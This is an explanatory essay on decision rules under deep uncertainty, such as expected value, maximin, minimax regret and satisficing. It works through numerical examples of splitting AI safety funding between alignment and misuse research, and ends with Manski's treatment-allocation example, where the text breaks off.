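# Spreading or concentrating AI safety research funding: expected value, minimax regret and robust decision rules

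## The funding decision and the five decision rules

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund it, but none of them can fund everything worth doing. Alignment researchers try to ensure that an AI system pursues the aims its developers intended, because a capable system with other aims might act against people and resist correction. Researchers who work on misuse try to stop people from using AI to build weapons or attack computer networks, or to limit the damage when someone does. A threat model is a specific account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, such as misaligned AI taking control or people misusing AI. Much safety research helps under one or two threat models and does little under the rest.

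A funder with a single budget therefore has to decide how far to trust its own judgement about the danger. It usually has a best-guess threat model, the one it thinks most likely, and it can concentrate by giving all or nearly all of the money to the research that model calls for. If the guess is wrong, most of the money will have gone to a problem that was not the pressing one. Or it can spread the budget over several programmes, knowing that some of the money will go to the wrong place. The better choice depends partly on what the programmes can achieve and partly on the rule the funder uses to turn uncertain beliefs into a decision. Statisticians and economists worked out the best-known rules for decisions under uncertainty around the middle of the twentieth century, for purposes unrelated to AI, and the rules give different answers.

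### Risk and deep uncertainty

Decision theory separates what a chooser controls from what it does not. The funder controls how it splits its budget, but it neither controls nor knows the scenario, which is the actual state of the world, such as one in which misaligned AI is the real danger. How well the funder does depends on both the split and the scenario.

How much the funder knows about the likelihood of each scenario matters a great deal. Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022), a philosophical study of decision rules for long-term policy, starts from a classification that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957. Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome. Under risk, an action may lead to several outcomes, but the chooser knows the probability of each, as at a roulette table. Under uncertainty in Luce and Raiffa's sense, the probabilities are unknown or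 not even meaningful. (The distinction between risk and uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921.) Later writers drew finer distinctions. A scheme by Warren Walker and colleagues has a level at which analysts can list the possible outcomes but do not understand the mechanisms well enough to assign a probability to any of them. At a deeper level of uncertainty, the scientific basis for the list is itself weak, and at the deepest level people do not know what they do not know.

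Deep uncertainty means that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. Mogensen and Thorstad count AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and biotechnology among the threats for which forecasts of a policy's long-run effects are very poor. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency.

A funder can still write down a number. The philosopher John Broome advises climate policymakers to estimate the probabilities as well as they can and stick with expected value. As Mogensen and Thorstad put it, the worry is that a policy that is best on the best-guess probabilities may be poor, or even catastrophic in expectation, on other probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. How much this worry should weigh depends on how wrong the guess would have to be before the decision changed, which is hard to judge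 without figures.

### Two programmes, two scenarios

Suppose the funder has two programmes to choose from, alignment research (A) and defence against misuse (B), and recognises two scenarios. In scenario M, misaligned AI is the real danger, and in scenario U, misuse is. The table gives the payoff from spending the whole budget on one programme.

| | Scenario M (misalignment) | Scenario U (misuse) |
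|---|---|---|
| Programme A (alignment research) | 10 | 1 |
| Programme B (defence against misuse) | 2 | 5 |

The numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured such payoffs. The unit is arbitrary, but a payoff of 10 means ten times as much good as a payoff of 1. Each programme does a little good in the scenario it was not designed for, since a system that reliably keeps to its developers' limits is presumably somewhat harder to misuse, and better network security might hinder a misaligned system as well as a criminal. The funder's best guess is that scenario M has a 60% probability.

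Let *a* be the share of the budget that goes to A, so that B receives 1 − *a*. Returns are linear: half the money achieves half the payoff. Real programmes probably show diminishing returns, where each further unit of money achieves less than the one before, and that is a separate reason to spread. Leaving it out makes it possible to see what the decision rules do by themselves. The payoffs of a split are then

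- in scenario M: 10*a* + 2(1 − *a*) = 2 + 8*a*
- in scenario U: 1*a* + 5(1 − *a*) = 5 − 4*a*

Moving the whole budget from B to A gains 8 if misalignment is the real danger and loses 4 if misuse is. Nearly all the results below follow from these two figures.

No split is plainly inferior to another, so none can be discarded before applying a decision rule. An option is inadmissible if some other option does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one, and the statistician Leonard Savage thought that a chooser should always discard such options. Here every split is admissible, because every increase in *a* helps in M and hurts in U. The same thing happens in much richer problems. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) study a policy maker who chooses what share of a population to put under a new policy,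 with payoffs linear in that share, as in the funding example. They prove that when even unlimited data can leave open whether the new policy is better than the old one, every rule for turning data into a decision is admissible, "no matter how exotic".

### Expected value and equal probabilities

The expected value of a split is the average of its payoffs over the scenarios, with each payoff weighted by the scenario's probability. If *p* is the probability of M,

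EV(*a*) = *p*(2 + 8*a*) + (1 − *p*)(5 − 4*a*) = 5 − 3*p* + (12*p* − 4)*a*.

At the best guess of *p* = 0.6, this comes to 3.2 + 3.2*a*. Funding only programme A gives 6.4, funding only programme B gives 3.2, and an even split gives 4.8. A funder who maximises expected value therefore gives everything to A.

Under this rule with linear returns, an uncertain funder never has a positive reason to hedge, because expected value is a straight line in *a* and so peaks at one end or the other. Savage (1972) makes the same point for mixtures of any number of options in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. The value of a mixture is a weighted average of the options' values, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

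The direction of the line depends only on whether 12*p* − 4 is positive, that is, whether the probability of M is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3 every split scores 4, and below 1/3 everything should go to B. The funder's estimate could therefore fall from 60% to 34% without changing the allocation. Whether Mogensen and Thorstad's worry matters in this case depends on the range of probabilities the evidence leaves open. Uncertainty between 40% and 80% makes no difference to the decision, but a range that extends down to 20% does, because at 20% programme A scores only 2.8 against 4.4 for B.

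A funder who distrusts its 60% estimate might use the Laplace criterion, or equal-probability rule. This rule gives each scenario the same probability, on the ground that there is no more reason to expect one than another, and then maximises expected value. With *p* = 1/2, programme A has an expected value of 5.5 and programme B 3.5, so all the money again goes to A. The rule still commits the funder to one precise set of probabilities, which depends on how many scenarios the funder has listed.

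Martin Starr objected in 1966 that the Laplace criterion is too sensitive to that one choice. As Mogensen and Thorstad explain, he proposed giving equal weight to all possible probability assignments and choosing the option that is best under the largest share of them. In the example, Programme A is best for every *p* from 1/3 to 1, which is two-thirds of the range, so Starr's criterion also gives the entire budget to alignment research.

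### Maximin

Other rules do without probabilities. Maximin picks the option whose worst payoff over all scenarios is highest:

choose *a* to maximise min(2 + 8*a*, 5 − 4*a*).

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes the reasoning behind maximin as assuming that the worst possible outcome will follow whatever one does, then making that outcome as good as possible. As *a* rises from zero, the payoff in M rises from 2 and the payoff in U falls from 5. The lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at 2 + 8*a* = 5 − 4*a*, which gives *a* = 1/4. The funder therefore puts a quarter of its money into alignment research and three-quarters into defence against misuse, and receives a payoff of 4 in either scenario.

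The statistician Abraham Wald devised the rule, which Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, dates to the 1940s, when statistical decision theory was just beginning. Wald compared a statistician's problem to a game against an opponent, Nature. He thought that someone who has no idea what Nature will do might reasonably prepare as if it meant harm, though he did not suppose that it does.

Maximin ignores how likely the funder thinks each scenario is, so a funder who was 95% sure of scenario M would still give three-quarters of its budget to programme B. At the original 60% probability of scenario M, the maximin split has an expected value of 4, compared with 6.4 for funding alignment research alone.

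Savage thought maximin untenable because it can lead people to ignore free evidence. In his example, the owner of a ladder suspects that it is defective. Replacing it costs 1 unit whether or not it is sound. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth 10 if it is defective. Under maximin, the owner replaces the ladder, even if free tests are available and whatever they suggest. This is because no plan can do better than a loss of 1 if the ladder is defective, and only replacing it regardless of the results is certain to do no worse. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a modern counterpart for their class of policy problems: a maximin policy maker keeps the status quo whatever the data.

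The funding example does not have this problem. A funder who could find out the true scenario before spending would get 10 in M and 5 in U. Its guaranteed payoff would rise from 4 to 5, so the information would be worth having even under maximin. The problem arises when one scenario is so bad that no option does better in it than the safe one. Some accounts of AI catastrophe may well describe such a scenario.

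### Minimax regret

Savage's remedy was to change what the chooser tries to keep small. Regret is the payoff lost in a scenario by not having chosen the option that was best for that scenario. If V(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of split *a* in scenario *s*,

regret(*a*, *s*) = (the highest payoff that any split could give in *s*) − V(*a*, *s*).

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret over all scenarios is smallest. Savage proposed it in 1951 in an article about Wald's work. He called regret "loss", and in his book he complained that the word "regret" is charged with emotion and might suggest that the chooser must discover the mistake. Regret here is only a difference between two payoffs, and a funder can incur it without ever learning which scenario was real.

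In scenario M, funding only A is best and yields 10, so the regret is 10 − (2 + 8*a*) = 8(1 − *a*). In scenario U, funding only B is best and yields 5, so the regret is 5 − (5 − 4*a*) = 4*a*. As *a* rises, the regret in M falls and the regret in U grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where 8(1 − *a*) = 4*a*. That gives *a* = 2/3, which means two-thirds of the budget goes to alignment research and the regret is 8/3, about 2.67, in either scenario. The largest regret would be 4 if the funder backed only A, and 8 if it backed only B.

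Savage's simplest example is a bet at even odds on an event to which the chooser is unwilling to assign a probability. Taking the bet leads to a regret of 1 if the event doesn't happen, and refusing it leads to a regret of 1 if it does, so under minimax regret the chooser should toss a fair coin. A funder can divide the money instead of choosing at random, and with linear returns the arithmetic is the same. Tossing a coin weighted two to one in favour of A would give the same average payoffs as giving A two-thirds of the money, but all the money would still go to one place.

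The 2/3 depends on measuring regret as a difference. Some analysts instead measure it as a fraction of the best payoff available in the scenario, a variant that Mogensen and Thorstad also describe. The funder's relative regret is then 0.8(1 − *a*) in M and 0.8*a* in U, so the rule gives an even split, which falls 40% short of the best payoff in either scenario. Differences are the usual choice, and they make sense when a unit of payoff means the same amount of good in every scenario.

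Savage also saw a use for the rule in committees whose members want the same things but assign different probabilities, and who must act together. Each member can work out how much expected value a proposal loses compared with the member's own favourite, and the group can choose the proposal for which the largest of these individual losses is smallest. Suppose that one board member puts the probability of M at 60% and another at 10%. By the formula for expected value, the first calculates that a split loses 3.2(1 − *a*) and the second that it loses 2.8*a*. The two losses are equal at *a* = 8/15, so a little over half the budget goes to A, and each member expects a loss of about 1.5. If instead one member were certain of M and the other certain of U, A's share would return to 2/3. Savage admitted that the procedure is "flagrantly undemocratic". An opinion counts the same whether one member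 holds it or twenty do, and the most extreme opinions determine the result.

Savage also criticized the rule when a single person uses it. In his example, someone in the early 1950s is offered an even-money bet on whether the internal combustion engine will be obsolete in American cars by 1970. A follower of minimax regret would toss a coin to choose a side, although almost anyone would have thought it a sound investment to bet against obsolescence, because the rule ignores whatever the chooser knows. Savage suggested that the rule becomes acceptable when the maximum regret it allows is quite small compared with the regret that other serious options risk. By the preface of June 1971, he had lost even that much confidence in it and listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the statistics in which he had been trained.

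By his earlier test, the funding example is a doubtful case. Splitting the money reduces the largest possible regret from 4 to 2.67, which still leaves a good deal. It also lowers expected value from 6.4 to 5.33, calculated at the 60% best guess. A funder with some confidence in that estimate has little reason to split the money. But if the funder suspects the estimate is close to meaningless, the loss of expected value is a weak objection to splitting, because it is calculated from the same estimate.

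### Satisficing

Satisficing has a different origin. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon was less concerned with unknown probabilities than with people who cannot do the calculations that theory requires. Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, recalls the budget dispute that started his thinking, which he met in a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's purpose but argued continually over how much money should go to physical upkeep and how much to supervising children's play. According to economics textbooks, they should have balanced the return on the last dollar spent on each. They could not, because nobody could measure those returns. The two men also pictured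 a playground differently, one as a green space in a grey city and the other as a place where children could play with adult help and guidance.

A funder of safety research is in a position closer to that of the Milwaukee officials than the table of payoffs suggests. The example assumes that the payoffs are known and only the scenario is uncertain, but an alignment researcher and a biosecurity expert may disagree about what a year of each other's work achieves in any given scenario.

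Simon's answer was that people look for something good enough. Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough by a set threshold, not the one that scores highest. In the original version a person searches through options one at a time and takes the first that meets an "aspiration level", which tends to rise when good options are plentiful and to fall when they are scarce. The form that suits the funder is one that Simon set out in the 1950s for choices with several possible outcomes: decide which outcomes would be satisfactory, then look for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. With a threshold *T*, the funder wants

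2 + 8*a* ≥ *T* and 5 − 4*a* ≥ *T*.

For *T* = 3, the condition in M requires *a* to be at least 1/8, and the condition in U requires it to be at most 1/2. Any split that gives alignment research between an eighth and a half of the budget therefore meets both conditions.

Simon warned that his procedure may yield no satisfactory option, or more than one. Both problems occur here, depending on the threshold *T*. At *T* = 2, every share from 0 to 3/4 is good enough. The range narrows as *T* rises, and at *T* = 4 only the maximin split, *a* = 1/4, remains. Above 4, no split meets the threshold in both scenarios. The result therefore depends mostly on the threshold, which the rule gives no way to set. Philosophers also dispute whether a chooser should ever settle for "good enough" when something better is available.

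Robust satisficing chooses the option that meets the threshold over the widest range of scenarios, so it can be used when no option passes in all of them. With only two scenarios, very different budgets can tie. At *T* = 5, every split that gives A at least 3/8 passes in M and fails in U, while giving everything to B passes in U and fails in M. The analysts who favour the rule work with much longer lists of possible futures.

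### Who gets most of the money

The table compares the rules' results. The expected values are based on the funder's best guess of 60%, even for the rules that don't use it.

| Rule | Share to A | Payoff in M | Payoff in U | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Equal probabilities | 1 | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Minimax regret | 2/3 | 7.33 | 2.33 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
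| Satisficing, threshold 3 | 1/8 to 1/2 | 3 to 6 | 4.5 to 3 | 3.6 to 4.8 | 7 to 4 |
| Maximin | 1/4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Researchers were already comparing such rules when Savage wrote his article. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) studied various rules using axioms, which are general conditions that one might want any method of choice to satisfy.

The cautious rules lead to different allocations, so dividing the rules into bold ones that concentrate funding and cautious ones that spread it is too simple. Under minimax regret, alignment research receives twice as much as the other programme. Under maximin it receives a third as much, and under satisficing with a threshold of 3 it receives at most half of the budget. Two funders who accept the same payoffs and 60% estimate, and who both want to avoid a bad result, could therefore still put most of their money into different programmes.

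Maximin and minimax regret divide the budget differently because they measure a bad result differently. Maximin uses the lowest payoff across the scenarios. A small amount of alignment money raises the payoff in M quickly, so the rest of the budget goes to scenario U, where even the best possible spending achieves only 5. Minimax regret compares each payoff with the best the funder could have achieved in the same scenario. Choosing the wrong programme loses 8 in M but only 4 in U, so the larger share of the money goes to M.

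## Funding the likeliest threat model: the expected-value case

With linear returns, a funder that maximises expected value gives its whole budget to one programme. Most of the debate over whether real donors should do this has been about ordinary charity. In 1997 the economist Steven Landsburg argued in the online magazine Slate that donors should concentrate their giving, and his critics have mostly challenged his assumptions.

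### Giving to one charity

Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, imagines a donor choosing between CARE, an aid agency, and the American Cancer Society. A donor who gives the first $100 to CARE has judged CARE the worthier cause. That gift made no visible difference to the number of hungry children, so the second $100 should go to CARE too. Uncertainty is no reason to switch, because the first gift already rested on a best guess from incomplete information and the donor has learned nothing since.

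Landsburg thinks investors' reason for diversifying doesn't apply to donors. A holding in Microsoft meets much of an investor's need for technology shares, so other needs then matter more, whereas a gift to CARE hardly reduces the need for the next one. He also asks what a donor to CARE would do on hearing that somebody else was about to give it $100. Few people would then switch to cancer research, even though the other person's $100 buys exactly as much as their own.

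The mathematics is short. An undated note called *The one charity theorem* treats the total good done as a function *u* of the amounts *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ that a donor gives to *n* charities. If *u* is smooth and the amounts are small, then

*u*(*x*) ≈ *u*(0) + *u*₁*x*₁ + … + *u*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where *u*ᵢ is the good that a first dollar does at charity *i*. This sum is largest when all the money goes to the charity with the highest *u*ᵢ. A donor who is unsure of these values can use the expected value of each, and the result still holds. It can fail if the gift is big enough to change the *u*ᵢ, or if there are thresholds, as when two charities each need a small sum to finish a project. Small donors can seldom exploit a threshold, because they don't know how much other people will give.

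In *On giving to charity*, Salmon objected that Landsburg treats a donor's total giving as fixed, which Salmon said was true of nobody he knew. The objection may be fair for households, which might give more in response to a second appeal, but a foundation dividing a set budget can't do that.

Landsburg suspected that people split their gifts for their own satisfaction. The economist Clair Null tested this with 200 real donors, who divided a gift between a charity they already supported and several international development charities. The charities received matching funds at different rates, so a dollar did more good at some than at others. Most donors gave to several development charities with similar missions, even though this lost them matching funds worth 25% of their gifts. Null attributes two-thirds of the splitting to the pleasure of giving. The remaining donors who split apparently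 did so because they disliked risk, which seems a better reason to split.

### Risk aversion on other people's behalf

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that risk aversion is not a good reason to split donations. He agrees with Landsburg that in simple cases a donor maximises expected utility by giving to one charity. But the philosopher Lara Buchak holds that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Snowden replies that choices about other people's lives differ from choices about one's own, and that someone choosing between gambles with other people's welfare should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare.

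The running example shows how much risk aversion could change. In Buchak's theory, a chooser counts the worst payoff in full and then adds the improvement available in the better scenario, with a weight that may be lower than its probability. A fairly cautious funder might square the probability, so that the 60% chance of scenario M counts as 36%. If alignment research gets more than a quarter of the budget, M is the better scenario, and with linear returns the value of a split is

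(5 − 4*a*) + 0.36(12*a* − 3) = 3.92 + 0.32*a*.

This still rises with *a*, though only slightly, so the funder gives everything to A. A more cautious funder who cubed the probability would give M a weight of about 22%. The value would then fall as *a* rises, and the funder would choose the maximin split, which gives A a quarter of the money. The funder switches when the weight on M falls below 1/3, which is also where an ordinary maximiser of expected value switches programmes.

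Snowden (2015) allowed for some risk aversion in giving over a lifetime. Avoiding risk in the short term may be part of a reasonable strategy if it keeps the donor motivated to give. Similar reasoning could perhaps apply to a foundation whose trustees might lose interest after a run of failed grants.

The payoffs in the calculation above also measure only the good the funder does, not how well the world is going otherwise. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that the risk-averse case for splitting depends on this. They describe a donor, Mustafa, who has $1,000 and a choice of two health charities, each with a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. If he splits the money, the chance that his gift achieves nothing might fall to about 25%. This makes his own contribution safer, but someone averse to bad states of the world has no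 similar reason to split. If the world would be much worse in M than in U whatever the funder did, a funder with that aversion would give M more than its 60% weight and put all the money into alignment research.

Greaves and colleagues test the preference for a safe contribution with a coin toss. If the agent does nothing, the world will have a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. One act adds 10 either way. Another adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails. An agent who dislikes risk in their own contribution will take the first act if the excess over 20 is small enough. Yet the second act is plainly better for the world, because it leaves a value of either 10 or slightly more than 20, at even odds, while the first leaves either 10 or 20 at the same odds.

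The preference can also leave a group worse off. In another of their cases, two donors each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does slight harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. If both donors choose the risky project, they are therefore certain to save four lives without doing any harm, whereas two safe projects would save the same number and do the harm twice. Two AI safety foundations could make a milder version of this mistake if each split its budget between alignment and misuse to make its own results steadier. With linear returns, they would achieve no more than if each specialised, and they might achieve less if both had to build expertise in both fields.

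### The likeliest threat and the best use of money

The argument so far supports funding only one programme, which is different from considering only one threat model. A funder can plan on its best-guess threat model alone, as if the others were false, or it can take the expectation over all the threat models and fund whatever does best on average. With linear returns and a 60% probability of misalignment, a funder would give everything to A under either method.

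If the probability of M drops to 40%, misuse becomes the likelier danger, and a funder planning on its best guess gives everything to programme B. But A has the higher expected value, 4.6 against 3.8, because alignment research achieves much more in the scenario it targets than misuse defence does in its own. The two methods put the entire budget into different programmes whenever the probability of M is between 1/3 and 1/2.

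With diminishing returns they come apart at 60% as well. Suppose that a programme's payoff grows with the square root of its share of the budget, so that a quarter of the money achieves half of what the whole budget would. The payoffs of a split become

- in scenario M: 10√*a* + 2√(1 − *a*)
- in scenario U: √*a* + 5√(1 − *a*)

A funder planning on M alone maximises the first line. At the best split, moving a dollar between the programmes no longer helps, so *a*/(1 − *a*) = (10/2)² = 25, and A gets 25/26 of the budget, or about 96%. Even this funder spends something on B, because B does a little good in M and the first dollars spent on it achieve the most.

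A funder who takes the expectation first averages each programme's payoff over the two scenarios. A whole budget is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 in A and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2 in B, so

EV(*a*) = 6.4√*a* + 3.2√(1 − *a*).

The same step now gives *a*/(1 − *a*) = (6.4/3.2)² = 4, and A gets 80%.

| Plan | Share to A | Payoff in M | Payoff in U | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | 100% | 10 | 1 | 6.40 |
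| Best split if M is certain | 96% | 10.20 | 1.96 | 6.90 |
| Best split over both scenarios | 80% | 9.84 | 3.13 | 7.16 |

A funder that plans on M alone gives defence against misuse about a fifth of the money it would give if it maximised expected value. Its expected value falls by only about 3.5%, because it does slightly better in M, but in U it loses more than a third of its payoff.

The best split now moves with every change in the estimate, from 59% for A when M has a probability of 40% to 91% when it has 80%. But in this example a serious error loses less value than before, because some money already goes to the right programme. A funder that uses 60% when the right probability is 20% loses 14% of the expected value it could have had, compared with 36% under linear returns.

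The best split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If payoffs grow with the 0.9th power of spending, so that half the money achieves 54% of the full payoff, the funder again puts almost all the money (99.9%) into A. Under logarithmic returns, where each doubling of a programme's budget adds the same amount, A gets 67%. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* calls logarithmic returns a fairly conservative assumption for altruistic projects. If real returns diminish more slowly, A should get more than 67%. The funder has to guess this curve as well as the probabilities, and it can affect the split just as much as they do.

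### When expected value spreads the money

The general condition is simplest when each programme helps against only one threat. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of the threat that programme *i* addresses, *S*ᵢ the stakes (the good at issue if the threat is real), and *f*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) the marginal return, meaning the share of those stakes that one more dollar secures when the programme already has *x*ᵢ. With smooth, diminishing returns, a budget maximises expected value when

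*p*ᵢ × *S*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) = λ

for every programme that receives money, with λ the same for all of them. A programme gets nothing if even its first dollar would achieve less than λ. If the products differed between two funded programmes, the funder could do better by moving a dollar from the lower to the higher. Where a programme helps in several scenarios, the left side becomes a sum over them.

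In the square-root example, a funder who has planned on M alone puts 96% into A, which breaks this condition. The next dollar would do two and a half times as much good in B as in A. With 80% in A, it would do equal good in either.

Probability is only one of the three factors. The most likely threat model can still be a poor place for the next dollar if earlier funding has already paid for the most productive work on it. Suppose other funders have put $96 million into A and $4 million into B, and square-root returns apply to the combined totals. The next dollar then achieves almost two and a half times as much in B. A small donor who thinks misalignment is the likelier danger should still give everything to defence against misuse. So should a funder with $20 million, which would bring the totals to $96 million for A and $24 million for B, a ratio of four to one. Under the same rule and probabilities,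 a funder with $50 million should keep that ratio by giving $24 million to A and $26 million to B.

Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* describes the same process among ordinary donors. If everyone gives to whichever charity does the most good, they fill its room for more funding, and later donors move on to the next. The group's money ends up spread across several charities, even though each donor gives to only one. Snowden thinks the most persuasive reasons for an expected-utility maximiser to give to several charities apply to large grant-making institutions and much less to typical individuals. A few foundations supply much of the money in AI safety, so those reasons may matter more there than his general rule of giving to one charity.

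Some programmes are more valuable when funded together. A technique for detecting deception in AI models is of little use without people who can test it on real systems, and those people need techniques to test. In the extreme case, where the benefit is proportional to the product of the two budgets, funding only one programme achieves nothing and an even split is best. Concentrating funding can be better when returns increase at first. If a laboratory achieves nothing below a certain size, for example, several underfunded laboratories may be worth less than one that is large enough to produce results.

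Money can also buy information. In the original linear example, a funder that learned the true scenario before spending would expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, while an uninformed funder expects 6.4. The uninformed funder could therefore spend up to a fifth of its budget on learning the scenario and be no worse off. Brian Tomasik, who writes on how to reduce suffering, recommends trying many charity start-ups to see which work best, and compares this to algorithms that deliberately test options that look inferior in case they turn out better. His advice is for giving that produces real feedback. Safety researchers can get feedback on whether a method works on present-day models, but they can't stage catastrophes to learn which threat model is correct, so this argument supports spreading funding across methods more than across threats.

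### Covering different assumptions

*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) was an early argument for spreading AI safety research across different assumptions. Viktoriya Krakovna is a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. She argued that because nobody knew what advanced AI systems would look like, different teams should work under different assumptions, so that at least some of them would turn out to be right. Research on present-day systems is useful if future systems resemble them, and more theoretical work makes sense if they don't. She drew similar divisions between teaching a system explicit rules and letting it learn from human feedback, and between systems built as a single agent and systems built from many limited parts.

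Krakovna thought a line of research was worthwhile if it helped "to cover the space of possible reasonable assumptions". Her example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. She also liked the idea of grantmakers screening proposals for quality and then choosing among them by lottery.

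Her argument fits expected value better than it may seem, if one success is enough. Suppose that three incompatible assumptions about future AI have probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, and that a team working under the true one has a 50% chance of solving the problem, independently of other teams. Two teams under the most likely assumption succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%. One team under each of the two most likely assumptions succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 47.5%. The second team adds more under the second most likely assumption because it can't duplicate the first team's success.

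This reasoning still limits coverage, because the 5% assumption deserves a team only after four teams are working under the first assumption and three under the second. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand wouldn't change the best split, so importance alone doesn't justify spreading funding. Krakovna's closing remark that AI safety was too important for putting all the eggs in one basket is therefore not a sufficient argument for spreading.

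The biggest change since 2017 is the amount of money. The grant programme that Krakovna praised for bringing new kinds of researchers into the field gave about $7 million to 37 projects in its first round, in 2015. Ten years later a single foundation planned to spend several times as much in five months. In the example with three assumptions, the field should ignore the least likely one if it can pay for only three teams, but not if it can pay for eight. More money therefore strengthens the case for covering unusual assumptions, as long as the teams are good enough.

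Another argument for spreading funding applies to grants that might do harm. Suppose one grant improves protection against misalignment by 4 and changes protection against misuse by somewhere between −2 and +1. The change could be negative because a more obedient system might also serve a criminal better. A second grant improves protection against misuse by 4 and changes protection against misalignment by between −1 and +1, with the possible harm arising perhaps because developers who feel safer release systems sooner. A funder who refuses to trade one danger against the other can't be sure that either grant is an improvement. Putting half the money in each guarantees a gain of at least 1.5 against misalignment and at least 1 against misuse. The funder should therefore evaluate the two grants together, since neither would pass by itself.

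This works only if the funder can't put the two dangers on one scale. If it can add them up, the first grant alone yields at least 4 − 2 = 2, and there is no need to hedge against doing harm. The same is true of any portfolio whose grants' worst cases add up to a gain, because at least one of those grants must have a positive worst case. But if the worst cases can't happen together, a portfolio can guarantee a gain even when no single grant does. For example, one grant might be worth anything from −1 to 2, and a second always worth 1 minus the value of the first. Either alone could do harm, but together they are always worth 1.

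### How two funders describe their choices

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research in 21 areas. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. A budget that grows with the quality of applications works like a fixed λ: a grant has to promise enough good per dollar, whichever area it comes from. That fits expected value with diminishing returns. The areas ranged from jailbreaks and deceptive behaviour to interpretability and theory, so the spread was mostly over approaches to making models safe, as in Krakovna's portfolio, and less over separate threat models. (The foundation also divides its money among broad worldviews, which is a different decision.)

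The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants largely with money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses marginal returns explicitly. In its main grant rounds, including the one in 2025, several recommenders each estimate how valuable further money would be to every applicant at each level of funding. Software uses these estimates to simulate how each recommender would spend a given budget, and the funders decide how much to entrust to each recommender. Each recommender's part of the process closely follows the marginal-return condition, but the fund as a whole works differently because it never has to settle on one set of probabilities. A recommender with an unpopular threat model can direct money to work on it without persuading the others, whereas Savage's committee had to find a single proposal that none of its members would regret too much.

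## Dividing patients between two treatments: how minimax regret produces a split

A funder that plans only on its best-guess threat model acts as if that model were true, because it has to act on something. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) that a planner can instead keep all the theories the evidence allows and still choose a policy by a sensible rule. He is responding to the economist Milton Friedman, who advised scientists to choose one among the theories that fit the evidence equally well, and admitted that the choice would be partly arbitrary. The rule Manski has mostly used is minimax regret, and his standard case is a planner who must assign patients to treatments.

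### Deriving the split

The planner is responsible for a large group of patients who are alike in everything a doctor can observe. An established treatment cures 50% of them. A new treatment cures somewhere between 30% and 90%, and the planner has no probabilities for the values in that range.

Such ranges can stay wide even after a good experiment. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, discusses the Perry Preschool Project, in which 67% of the children who received preschool finished high school, compared with 49% of the control group. An official who wants to offer preschool without requiring it also needs to know which parents would enrol their children and how those children would respond. Manski calculates that, without assumptions about either, the graduation rate under such a policy could be anywhere from 16% to 100%.

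Let *v* be the known cure rate, *w* the unknown one, *L* and *H* the lower and upper ends of *w*'s range, and *d* the share of patients who get the new treatment. The overall cure rate is (1 − *d*)*v* + *dw*, which can fall short of the best possible result in two ways.

- If the new treatment is better, everyone should have had it. The regret is (1 − *d*)(*w* − *v*), which is largest when *w* = *H*.
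- If the new treatment is worse, nobody should have had it. The regret is *d*(*v* − *w*), which is largest when *w* = *L*.

As in the funding example, the largest regret is smallest where the two are equal:

(1 − *d*)(*H* − *v*) = *d*(*v* − *L*), which gives *d* = (*H* − *v*)/(*H* − *L*).

With *v* = 0.5, *L* = 0.3 and *H* = 0.9, the share is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. Out of 900 patients, 600 get the new treatment and 300 the old one. If the new treatment cures 90%, the planner cures 690 patients but could have cured 810. If it cures 30%, the planner cures 330 but could have cured 450. The shortfall is 120 either way. Giving everyone the new treatment risks a shortfall of 180, and giving it to nobody risks 360.

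The same reasoning works when both options are uncertain. Each option's share is its largest possible advantage over the other, divided by the sum of the two largest advantages. In the running example, alignment research is ahead by 8 in scenario M and defence against misuse is ahead by 4 in scenario U, so alignment research gets 8/12, or two-thirds, of the funding. Two-thirds of the patients likewise get the new treatment, because its largest advantage (0.4) is twice the old one's (0.2).

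### The other rules with the same patients

A planner who maximizes expected value gives every patient the treatment with the higher mean cure rate. If the planner thinks all cure rates between 30% and 90% are equally likely for the new treatment, its mean is 60% and every patient receives it. A more pessimistic planner, who expects a mean of 49%, gives it to nobody.

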